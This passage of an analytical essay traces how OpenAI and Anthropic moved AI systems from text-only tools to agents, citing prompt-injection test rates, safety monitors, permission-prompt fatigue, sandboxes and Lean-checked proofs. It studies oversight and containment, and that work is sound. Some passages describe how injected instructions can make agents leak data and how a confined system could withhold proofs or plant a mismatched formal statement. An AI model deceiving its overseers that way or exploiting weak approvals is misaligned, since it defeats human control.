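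This argument fits trading and chess unusually well, because speed decides who wins in trading and anyone can see who won a chess game. Much other work involves a person because its purpose is to satisfy that person's preferences. Choosing a holiday, for example, takes time partly because the traveller has to find out what she wants. Gwern's own reading list includes K. Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which predicted that narrow tools would win economically despite the advantages of agents.

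### Gwern's argument from intelligence

Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be better at answering questions. His proof is that an agent can act as a tool by choosing only to communicate, so it can always match a tool and will beat one wherever actions help. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

The rest of his case consists of examples. An image classifier trained on 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat will tend to label everything a dog, and it would improve much faster if it could select more photographs of cats to train on. A program that can control how long it computes can use more of that time on hard problems. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. That made it about as good as a professional, and it became superhuman only after playing against itself and trying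 positions that no human game had contained.

ChatGPT's history partly supports this argument. Most of the original model's ability came from predicting a fixed body of text, the tool-like method that Gwern expected to fall behind. Later models improved when OpenAI trained them by trial and error and let them use tools. OpenAI reported that o3, a model it released in April 2025, scored about 20% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and about 25% when it could browse and run code. The agent that OpenAI launched three months later scored about 42%. Some of these gains may come from finding answers online.

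An AI system can choose what to study, think for longer and run calculations inside a sandbox, and it needs little more than read access to look something up. These actions help make it more intelligent, and none of them requires the power to buy, send or delete anything. An owner could therefore accept the whole intelligence argument and still keep most outgoing channels shut, because only the economic argument gives a reason to open them.

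### Text, plugins and code

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. It said in *Introducing ChatGPT* that it wanted feedback on the system's strengths and weaknesses. ChatGPT had no internet connection and knew little about events after 2021. OpenAI warned that it could give plausible but wrong answers, follow harmful instructions and show bias. The company had trained the model to refuse inappropriate requests and used a filter to catch some unsafe content. At this stage ChatGPT was a tool AI, because its text had no effect unless a reader acted on it.

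ChatGPT was only a text window for less than four months. On 23 March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, which connected it to other companies' services, including travel sites, shops and restaurant bookings. The stated reason was openly commercial: users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT launched. OpenAI also warned that plugins could take harmful or unintended actions, or make fraudsters more capable. Testers it had asked to attack the system found that unprotected plugins could send fraudulent emails and get around safety restrictions. Plugins could also be exploited through prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions to the model in text that it will read. OpenAI first released plugins to a small group of users and developers.

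OpenAI made two of the plugins itself. The first was a web browser that could fetch pages but not submit forms, a limit OpenAI chose because transactions carry more risk. The browser could still send information out, because a web address can contain text. If somebody tricked the model, it could leak a user's private details just by requesting a page.

The second, a code interpreter, let ChatGPT write Python programs and run them. OpenAI ran the programs in a sandbox with no internet access. It acknowledged that this restriction made the interpreter less useful, but thought the restriction was "the right initial tradeoff". Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month plan, got the browser in May 2023 and the interpreter in July.

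On 3 July 2023, OpenAI closed one of these channels by switching off the browser. Users could ask for the full text of a page and sometimes get it, which was unfair to the page's owner. Subscribers went without the browser for about 12 weeks, until late September, and OpenAI accepted this for the sake of outsiders. Those outsiders included publishers with lawyers, who are much better placed to object than the unknown victims of a future accident.

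### A browser that fills in forms

The limit on forms lasted 22 months, until OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025. Operator was an agent that used a web browser as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. It was first available to US subscribers on the $200-a-month Pro plan. OpenAI said it would save people time on everyday tasks such as ordering groceries, and give businesses new ways to reach customers.

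Operator could now complete the transactions that OpenAI had excluded in 2023. OpenAI named misuse, mistakes by the model, and prompt injection from websites as risks. It trained the model to ask before placing an order or sending an email, to hand control back when a site needed a password or payment details, and to refuse some tasks, such as bank transfers. In OpenAI's tests on 31 prompt-injection scenarios, attacks succeeded 62% of the time against an unprotected model and 23% of the time against the released model on its own. A separate monitor, which paused the session when it detected something suspicious, caught 99% of a further set of attacks. The safeguards worked quite well in these tests, but attackers change their methods once a product is on sale.

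ChatGPT agent followed on 17 July 2025 for the Pro, Plus and Team plans. It combined Operator with deep research, a feature that gathers and summarises information from many websites, and OpenAI advertised it as doing work "using its own computer". *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, a commentary on the launch, describes how it could also connect to apps such as Gmail and GitHub, a site where programmers store code. An agent that can read somebody's email while browsing strangers' websites is an obvious target for prompt injection, because it has access to both the private data and any instructions hidden on those sites.

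OpenAI said of the agent that "with this model there are more risks than with previous models", according to News Sniffer's *OpenAI launches personal assistant capable of controlling files and web browsers*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that criminals would try to trick agents in ways the company could not predict, and advised users to give the agent only the access it needed. He wrote that OpenAI would warn users heavily and "give users freedom to take actions carefully if they want to", in a post quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI just launched its new ChatGPT agent*. The agent still had to ask the user before it did anything consequential.

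As another precaution at launch, OpenAI treated the agent as "High" in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous abilities. "High" in biology means that a model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but it applied the safeguards for that level, including automatic checks on conversations about biology.

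OpenAI thought the risk had risen, though the evidence was uncertain, so it added a filter that limited what the agent would discuss. The filter was a real restriction, and it hindered some biologists with innocent questions. But OpenAI still went ahead with the new channels, leaving the agent's browser, its computer and its connections to other apps open.

### Agents that work unprompted

In spring 2026 OpenAI began selling companies workspace agents that do whole jobs, including one that researches sales leads, drafts follow-up emails and updates the customer database. The agents were free until 6 May and then cost credits, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT*. Administrators were given tools to control and monitor them.

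ChatGPT Work came out on 9 July for the Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans, with Plus and Business to follow within days, as MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026) reported. It can run tasks on a schedule, and the desktop app that came with it has a built-in browser. Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related* quotes OpenAI's assurance that users decide what the agent can access and when it needs approval. Employers can also restrict the browser and the connected tools, and authorise sensitive actions in advance, according to SiliconANGLE.

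With Operator, a person looked at each order before it went through. OpenAI kept this safeguard but let companies loosen it by authorising a whole class of actions before seeing any of them. That is sensible for routine database updates, and it also removes the delay on which Gwern's economic argument depends.

When OpenAI introduced a product called Presence on 22 July 2026, it wrote that the difficulty for companies was now making agents reliable enough for valuable tasks, rather than "proving that AI agents can work" (OpenAI, 2026). Presence agents answer customers, use company systems, take approved actions, and pass on difficult cases.

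OpenAI announced dots on 29 September, and its *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents built to handle everything". They run on GPT-6 Astra, a model whose full hacking abilities OpenAI reserves for selected users. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud and can reach over 4,000 apps, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*. It remembers earlier work and signs in to websites with saved passwords, which the model does not see. When it has no task, it looks through the connected apps for ways to help.

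OpenAI allows a dot working unprompted in the background only to read. It cannot send messages, change anything in an app or control the browser. The 2023 browser had the same rule, but a dot is much more capable and can read far more about its owner's life. Purchases through ChatGPT's wallet require the owner's approval and a biometric check such as a fingerprint. With the owner's approval, a dot can also pay with a card that a shop already has on file. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* advises owners to set a consistent rule for both payment methods.

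In December 2026 OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide and to Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, and switched them on by default for Enterprise customers. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that detects a price cut on a television its owner has just bought and starts a refund request "once you approve". OpenAI had thus kept the approval requirement for spending money for nearly two years, since Operator, while relaxing almost all the other restrictions.

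The requirement that users approve purchases may have lasted because it protects the same people it inconveniences. Approving a purchase takes a few seconds, and a customer who received a television she hadn't ordered would complain to OpenAI at once. A stranger who receives unwanted emails from an agent has less influence over OpenAI because he has no account to cancel.

OpenAI keeps its models more confined before release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training a model without live internet access, then relying more on alignment and other controls once customers have the model.

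### Did customers cause it?

OpenAI's statements and prices suggest a commercial motive. It said users had asked for plugins, gave nearly every new channel to paying customers first, and charges companies for workspace agents by usage. It also faced pressure from rivals. The Indian Express says dots is widely seen as an answer to Meta's personal agent, Muse, which had about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, accidentally called dots "Muse" in an interview.

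The growth in users is much weaker evidence. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Altman's figures in Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). Nearly all of that growth came before the July 2025 agent could have had much effect. Growth then slowed. ChatGPT passed 900 million in late February 2026 and was still just short of a billion in late July, seven months after OpenAI's target date, according to The Information. OpenAI later announced more than a billion active users across its models, and CTV News' *OpenAI says it has more than 1 billion active users* mentions stronger competition as a reason for the delay. A product with 800 million users is running out of new ones, so the slowdown doesn't show that agents put people off.

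Most users could not have come to ChatGPT for its agent, which OpenAI launched only on paid plans. OpenAI's *Accelerating the next phase of AI* reports over 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers in early 2026, so only about one user in 18 paid.

Revenue is a better measure, because OpenAI charges for autonomy. In January 2026 Friar put annualised revenue, the latest month's sales multiplied by 12, at $2 billion for 2023, $6 billion for 2024 and over $20 billion for 2025. The Business Times reported more than $40 billion in August 2026. But revenue tripled between 2023 and 2024, before OpenAI sold any agent that could use a browser. Friar linked the growth to computing capacity, which rose almost tenfold from 2023 to 2025.

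The models also became more accurate over these years, and companies bought more subscriptions. Business customers supplied over 40% of revenue by early 2026. A trial of advertising to people reading answers reached $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks. To isolate the effect of autonomy, OpenAI would have to give the agent to a random half of similar customers and compare how many in each half kept paying. It could easily run this trial and may have done so, but it has published no result.

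### What people asked for

Evidence on what people do with ChatGPT points to a different kind of demand. In September 2025, Aaron Chatterji, Thomas Cunningham, David Deming and other OpenAI staff and academic economists published *How People Use ChatGPT*. They used AI models to classify a large sample of messages from May 2024 to June 2025, so that no researcher read anybody's conversations.

The researchers sorted messages by what the user wanted. About 49% were "asking", which means seeking information or advice, 40% were "doing", which means requesting a piece of work such as a draft or a program, and 11% were "expressing", which covers chat and statements that call for neither. Asking grew faster than doing over the year, and by late June 2025 it made up about 52% of messages, against 35% for doing.

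Most of the 40% of messages classed as "doing" did not need an agent either. "Doing" includes requests such as "make this email more polite", which the model answers with text that the user then sends or discards. At work, 56% of messages were "doing", and about three-quarters of those were writing tasks. The ChatGPT of November 2022 could have attempted most of these tasks, though not as well.

The study has three limits. Its sample ended three weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, so it could not show whether people would move to an agent once they had one. It left out the business plans, whose customers have the most to gain from automation. It also counted messages, which tends to understate the value of agents. If someone asks ChatGPT nine quick questions and then gives an agent an hour's paperwork, only one of her ten messages is for the agent, but it may be worth more to her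 than the other nine together.

It does show that after two and a half years, with browsing and code available for most of that time, people still used ChatGPT mainly for text. That fits Karnofsky's picture, in which people consult a tool, better than Gwern's, in which customers are impatient to stop being involved.

### Which prediction came true

Gwern and the other critics were right that a leading developer would not stop at AI that only gives advice. In under four years, OpenAI went from a text window to agents with passwords and payment methods. At several steps, it said the new channel was riskier than the old one but opened it anyway because people would find it useful. OpenAI did this as an ordinary product decision, with warnings and consent screens, whereas Karnofsky had imagined that only a reckless programmer would do it.

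This supports Feynman's argument, though less than the sequence alone suggests. OpenAI had usually built and tested a safeguard before it opened a channel, so the evidence about safety was also changing. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the safeguards improved as fast as the agents' reach grew. The move from the read-only browser to Operator is the clearest case of OpenAI relaxing a limit to meet demand, because the company had explained in 2023 why transactions were dangerous, and its tests in 2025 showed that the danger remained.

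The prediction that agents would displace tools has not come true. Millions of people use ChatGPT in both ways, and OpenAI doesn't have to choose between them, because it can offer an agent to some subscribers without taking anything away from those who only want a recipe. A fairly small group of customers who will pay for actions can therefore be enough reason to open a channel between the model and the outside world, even if most users would never have asked for it. Many people still want plain answers, but that does little to keep the model confined, since the same model may be signing in to someone else's accounts.

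## Permission prompts and sandboxes in coding agents

OpenAI decided which channels to open for ChatGPT. A programmer who uses a coding agent makes much of that decision herself, and may make it a hundred times a day. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, runs on her own computer, where it can read and change her files and run commands that can do almost anything she could do there. She is responsible for restricting it, and the stricter she is, the more of her own time she loses.

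### Three settings

Claude Code could originally read files freely, but it showed the programmer every change and nearly every command and waited for her approval. This protects her from almost any harmful action if she reads and understands the prompt. But she can't start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out.

Anthropic added a sandbox in October 2025. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the operating system lets the agent change files only in the project's folder and connect only to approved servers. The agent works without asking inside those limits and asks permission to go beyond them. The sandbox needs both limits, because an agent with unrestricted network access could send private files to a stranger, and one that could change any file could get out of the sandbox. The sandbox enforces its limits whether or not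 the programmer is paying attention, but she can approve exceptions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because users must configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation.

In the third setting, the agent acts without asking and without a sandbox. Anthropic's name for this option includes the word "dangerously". It takes no time and needs no upkeep, but only the model's own judgement protects the user's files from a bad command.

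*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) classifies agents by the role they leave to the user. An approver must agree to consequential actions, while an observer can only watch and use an emergency off switch. An approver who stops reading the requests is in effect an observer, and the paper lists "meaningless approvals" as an open problem for the approver role.

### Seventeen minutes a day

Suppose a programmer gets 100 permission prompts a day and spends 10 seconds on each, or about 17 minutes in total. A sandbox that removes 80% of the prompts would cut this to a little over 3 minutes.

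Anthropic reported a slightly larger cut, 84%, from its staff's use of the sandbox. It did not say how many people or sessions this covered, or how it made the comparison. Its engineers also know the tool unusually well, so other users may find it harder to configure a sandbox that fits their work.

Saving 13 minutes in an eight-hour day does little to change a programmer's output. More time is lost to prompts that nobody is there to answer. If the programmer is away for ten of the 100 prompts and each waits 12 minutes, the agent is idle for two hours. With a fifth as many prompts, and the programmer away for the same share of them, it is idle for 24 minutes. Gwern's economic argument applies here on a small scale.

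### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports an earlier figure of 93%, based on usage data sent back by the software. Anthropic gives no sample size or period for either number, so the difference is not good evidence of a trend.

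Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve prompts without reading them. It says this "approval fatigue" appeared within weeks of launch. But a careful user would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly all of them were harmless, and Anthropic says that most probably are.

We can't tell from the approval rate alone which is true. Suppose that five of 1,000 requests are dangerous. An attentive user rejects all five, along with 25 harmless ones she dislikes for other reasons. An inattentive user rejects one of the dangerous requests and 29 of the harmless ones. Both approve 97% of the requests, but the inattentive user approves four dangerous ones.

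Some of Anthropic's other figures suggest that most requests are harmless. Its researchers used a model to classify 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, and it classified only 0.8% as irreversible. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work, so they can be selective when a question interests them. But a plan is easier to object to than a command, and many of those rejections probably concern taste more than danger.

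A better test is to slip a dangerous request in among the ordinary ones. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this, and also recommends recording how long people take to approve requests and how often they edit or reject them. If approvals are a formality, the paper argues, the agent has more autonomy than the company's policy states.

Anthropic ran such a test on 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor, who worked on a coding task in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. About 17% of those who saw it early rejected it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen at least 50 prompts.

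The decline fits the fatigue explanation, although each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. But fatigue cannot be the main problem if 83% of testers approved the command early in the session. Perhaps they had learned to click through prompts in other software, or did not understand the command. They also had little to lose, because neither the code nor the computer was theirs. A programmer guarding her own files might do better than 13.6%, but she would have to do much better for the prompts to give her real protection.

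The two readings are compatible. People probably stop reading the prompts partly because the prompts are nearly always harmless.

### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's supervision varies with experience, using interactive Claude Code sessions by everyone who signed up after 19 September 2025. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

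Anthropic published this on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day since signing up. These heavy users may have wanted to give the agent more autonomy from the start. Claude Code also put every new user on manual approval, so part of the rise may come from people finding the setting they would have chosen anyway. Growing trust could plausibly explain the rest.

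Experience can be a poor guide to rare dangers. Even 1,000 harmless commands in a row are still consistent with a harm rate of almost 0.3%. At 100 commands a day, that is nearly one harmful command every three days.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they have moved from approving each step to watching the work and intervening. But when it classified 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply technical context or corrections, and the next, at 17%, was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users are supervising the agent, but mostly for the quality of its work. An interruption may also come too late to stop an irreversible action.

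Based on these results, Anthropic advised lawmakers against requiring a person to approve every action, because such a rule would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and so has a commercial interest in this advice, but the later experiment with the testers supports it.

By mid-2026, many users had largely stopped reviewing the agent's actions before they ran. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. Among people who used Claude Code from the command line, 49.5% had written a standing rule allowing some commands to run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of the sessions without prompts may have been safe because they ran in the ready-made container that Anthropic offers for unattended use, but the published figure does not count those sessions separately.

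This complicates the explanation that ChatGPT's purchase approvals lasted because they protect the same people they inconvenience. Claude Code's prompts do too, at least when the danger is to the user's own files. The number of prompts also seems to matter. A shopper approves a few purchases a week and would notice a wrong one, while a programmer approves dozens of commands a day and rarely sees one go wrong.

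### Software in place of the user

Since March 2026, Anthropic has offered an auto mode in which a second model, instead of the user, reviews risky kinds of action before they happen. It blocks any that look irreversible, destructive, or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent tries another way or asks the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

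Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester experiment, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only six that they had rejected. In earlier trials, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 10% to 30%.

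Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Nobody assigned users to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Auto mode has to review actions better than people do in practice, and people review them poorly. Anthropic wrote that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Evidence that people review badly thus helps a developer that wants to remove a human check, even if the developer's own tedious prompts were one of the causes.

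Anthropic also had a commercial motive. It reports that auto-mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), though these users may already have been more productive before they switched. Because Anthropic tested the replacement before making it the default, this case supports Feynman less than the case of users who simply turned the prompts off.

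### A box that helps with the work

Safety and usefulness do not trade off at a fixed rate, because a setting with fewer interruptions can also be safer. Compared with prompts that hardly anyone reads, a sandbox saves time and also stops the agent from changing files outside the project or contacting unknown servers without permission. The agent may still read private files, but it has fewer places to send them. A tired user can still approve an exception without thinking, but she gets far fewer chances to do so, and the rest of the protection does not depend on her attention.

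Sandboxing can also make the remaining prompts more useful. A programmer who gets 20 prompts a day could spend 50 seconds on each and use the same 17 minutes as 100 hurried approvals of 10 seconds each. These prompts would concern actions outside the sandbox, where a second look is most likely to matter. Anthropic has not published figures on whether people read them more carefully.

The sharashkas, Soviet prison laboratories, worked for a similar reason, since their builders designed the prison around the prisoners' work. Anthropic now varies an agent's confinement according to who uses it. Most Claude Code users can read commands, so it lets them approve exceptions. Users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, often can't, so Anthropic designed it to run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the real one, and to access only the folder the user has chosen.

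How much a sandbox helps depends on where its boundary lies. If an agent must constantly download software and query outside services, the programmer will either spend her time adjusting the sandbox or stop using it. Each channel she has to open makes the agent more useful but less confined.

Better containment also encourages developers to give agents access that could do more damage. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have rejected out of hand giving Claude enough access to take down an internal company service, but such access is now routine there. It explains that as agents become able to do the work of a person or a team, "the cost of not deploying grows", and adoption becomes worthwhile as long as products can be made safe. Anthropic is using the third premise of the argument from usefulness as a reason to build better containment.

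### Code review under a "2x" target

A sandbox limits what the agent does while it works, but the program it writes later runs outside the sandbox, in somebody's product. At most software companies, the last check before that happens is code review, in which a colleague reads a pull request before the author merges it into the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this check at a medium-sized company that makes customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

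The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because more people contributed, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84% of pull requests. Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives roughly the following numbers.

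| For every 100 pull requests before the target | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People therefore reviewed far more code than before and commented on more of it. They still fell behind, and the number of changes that no person had looked at grew about ninefold.

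Reviewers did not give AI-written code lighter treatment than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-authored ones were just as likely to get a human review and took about 20% longer to merge after that review. The company kept up by letting more changes skip human review, and late in the period it began approving some automatically.

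As with the permission prompts, a lighter check may mean neglect or that there was little to find. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality. Neither measure would reveal undiscovered security flaws or code that becomes hard to maintain.

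The target's role is less certain. Output barely changed when the chief technology officer announced the target. Each developer's output rose about 12% when they started using AI, and kept rising with use. The target counted merged pull requests but not reviews, so it rewarded speed over checking, but data from one company cannot show what would have happened without it. The company was also unusually keen on AI.

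Open-source projects offer a comparison that doesn't depend on one employer's target. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people had written with AI were closed without explicit review. By contrast, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in the public code of 224 organisations working on AI, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap vanished when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that review drops most when a few people use AI to produce many changes.

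## Mathematical proofs and closed government networks

Reviewers at the company with the "2x" target fell behind because somebody has to read code to judge it. In mathematics, a computer can do most of the checking. A proof is also worth having even if its author has no internet connection, bank card or email account, so mathematics is a good test of the premise that confinement wastes much of an AI system's value. Classified government networks test the same premise in another way, because the people who want the answers work on the same closed network as the model.

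### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs mechanically. Somebody writes the theorem and then its proof in Lean's formal language, in which every symbol has one exact meaning. A small program at Lean's core, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules of logic.

Suppose the theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. Formally, if a = 2k and b = 2m for some whole numbers k and m, then a + b = 2n for some whole number n. The proof supplies n = k + m and cites the rule that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m). The kernel confirms that the rule applies and gives the required equation. It would reject a proof that supplied n = k × m instead.

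Only the kernel and the rules need to be sound, so a reader doesn't have to trust the author, and an AI may find the proof by methods that nobody understands. A proof can still use two loopholes. It can contain the word "sorry", which makes Lean accept a gap provisionally, or it can add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean can list both on request.

This allows a very narrow channel. People could write the formal statements, and a confined AI could write the proofs and pass them to a copy of Lean inside the box. Only Lean's verdicts would leave. For 4,000 theorems, that is at most 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes, about the size of a short paragraph. A low-bandwidth oracle could lie, but this system could not get a false theorem accepted without finding a bug in Lean's kernel. Without such a bug, it could mislead people only by withholding proofs it had found. The owner would still have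 to run Lean in a separate sandbox, because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean reads it.

A true theorem can still be harmful. If a confined AI proved that a certain short program quickly factors large numbers, anyone with the program could break much of the encryption now in use. Checking proofs mechanically keeps out false answers, but people still have to decide which questions are safe to ask.

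### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI made much more of an unreleased model's work public, publishing the full text of 722 manuscripts that cover 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and an average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

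International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists claimed proofs of a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis and of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many computing problems. Another manuscript claims that a computer can multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps, compared with the previous record of about n^2.37. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz comparing this to Bob Beamon's long jump, which broke the world record by more than half a metre.

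Fewer than half of the main results came with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted 127 problems with Lean proofs, about a third of the 372. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) later reported a share of about 42%. The difference may be due to OpenAI's promise to add more Lean proofs over time, or the two articles may have counted differently.

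Two months earlier, OpenAI had published ten results, each with a formal proof that a machine could recheck, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). The checked share fell as the output grew, much as the share of human-reviewed code did at the software company. It isn't clear that the effort of checking was the reason. In September OpenAI had announced that the same model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. The solution took 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. But some branches of mathematics may need definitions that nobody has yet written in Lean.

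Errors turned up almost immediately. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three, none of which had Lean proofs, and revised 14 more. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but that figure is not an error rate, because nobody could have read most of the manuscripts by then.

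Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain possibly serious errors. He was most worried about the results without Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, but Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the texts he looked at cited other mathematicians better. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

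### What the check leaves open

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to judge whether that statement means what everybody thinks it means.

The twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. It was still unproved when Lean's users began formalising such conjectures. Somebody might formalise it as the claim that for every number n, there are two different primes p and q above n with (p − q)² ≤ 4. With ordinary subtraction, this expresses the conjecture. But Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) don't include negatives, so Lean defines 11 − 13 as 0 when working with them. If p is the smaller prime, the square is then always 0, and the formal statement means only that there are always two more primes, which the ancient Greeks knew. Lean would correctly accept a proof of that statement,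 and a careless reader would mistake it for a proof of the twin prime conjecture.

An expert in both Lean and the subject has to read the formal statement and every definition it uses to check that it matches the intended theorem. This is far less work than reading a proof of several hundred pages. A confined system that wrote its own formal statements could introduce a mismatch on purpose, so people should write the statements or at least check them independently.

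Lean also does not check the paper that accompanies the formal proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. It wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. When asked to translate this argument into Lean, the model found the right factors and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

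This happens because the model keeps revising its Lean text until Lean accepts it, and Lean accepts any valid proof of the theorem. If the written argument is wrong, the model can produce an accepted proof only by departing from that argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. At one point the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives (rates of change), but the closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean proof uses a different method and reaches a different bound on the effect of pressure. They say the Lean proof doesn't show that the paper is right, but they don't claim the paper is wrong. Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct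 proofs.

When a confined AI produces a Lean proof and an accompanying paper, the proof is formally checked, but the paper is ordinary persuasive text. This difference matters a good deal because readers may trust the paper as if it had been checked too. A mathematician who borrows a lemma from page 95 of the paper is again relying on the author.

Lean also cannot check whether a result is new. Scientific American reported that the key step in an earlier OpenAI result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

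### Mathematicians want more than a verdict

A single bit would tell a mathematician that a theorem is true, but most mathematicians also want to know why. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned in a letter that using open problems as tests for AI models could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues had signed it by early October, according to Hindustan Times.

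Critics of the October release therefore mostly asked OpenAI to disclose more. Sutherland wanted to see the thousands of problems the model had failed to solve. He also said that people should treat claims about solving problems with a single prompt as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The mathematician in Feynman's story wanted to correspond with the machine after he got his proof. Sutherland is asking out of scientific caution, but his request also gives OpenAI a reason to let outsiders use the model.

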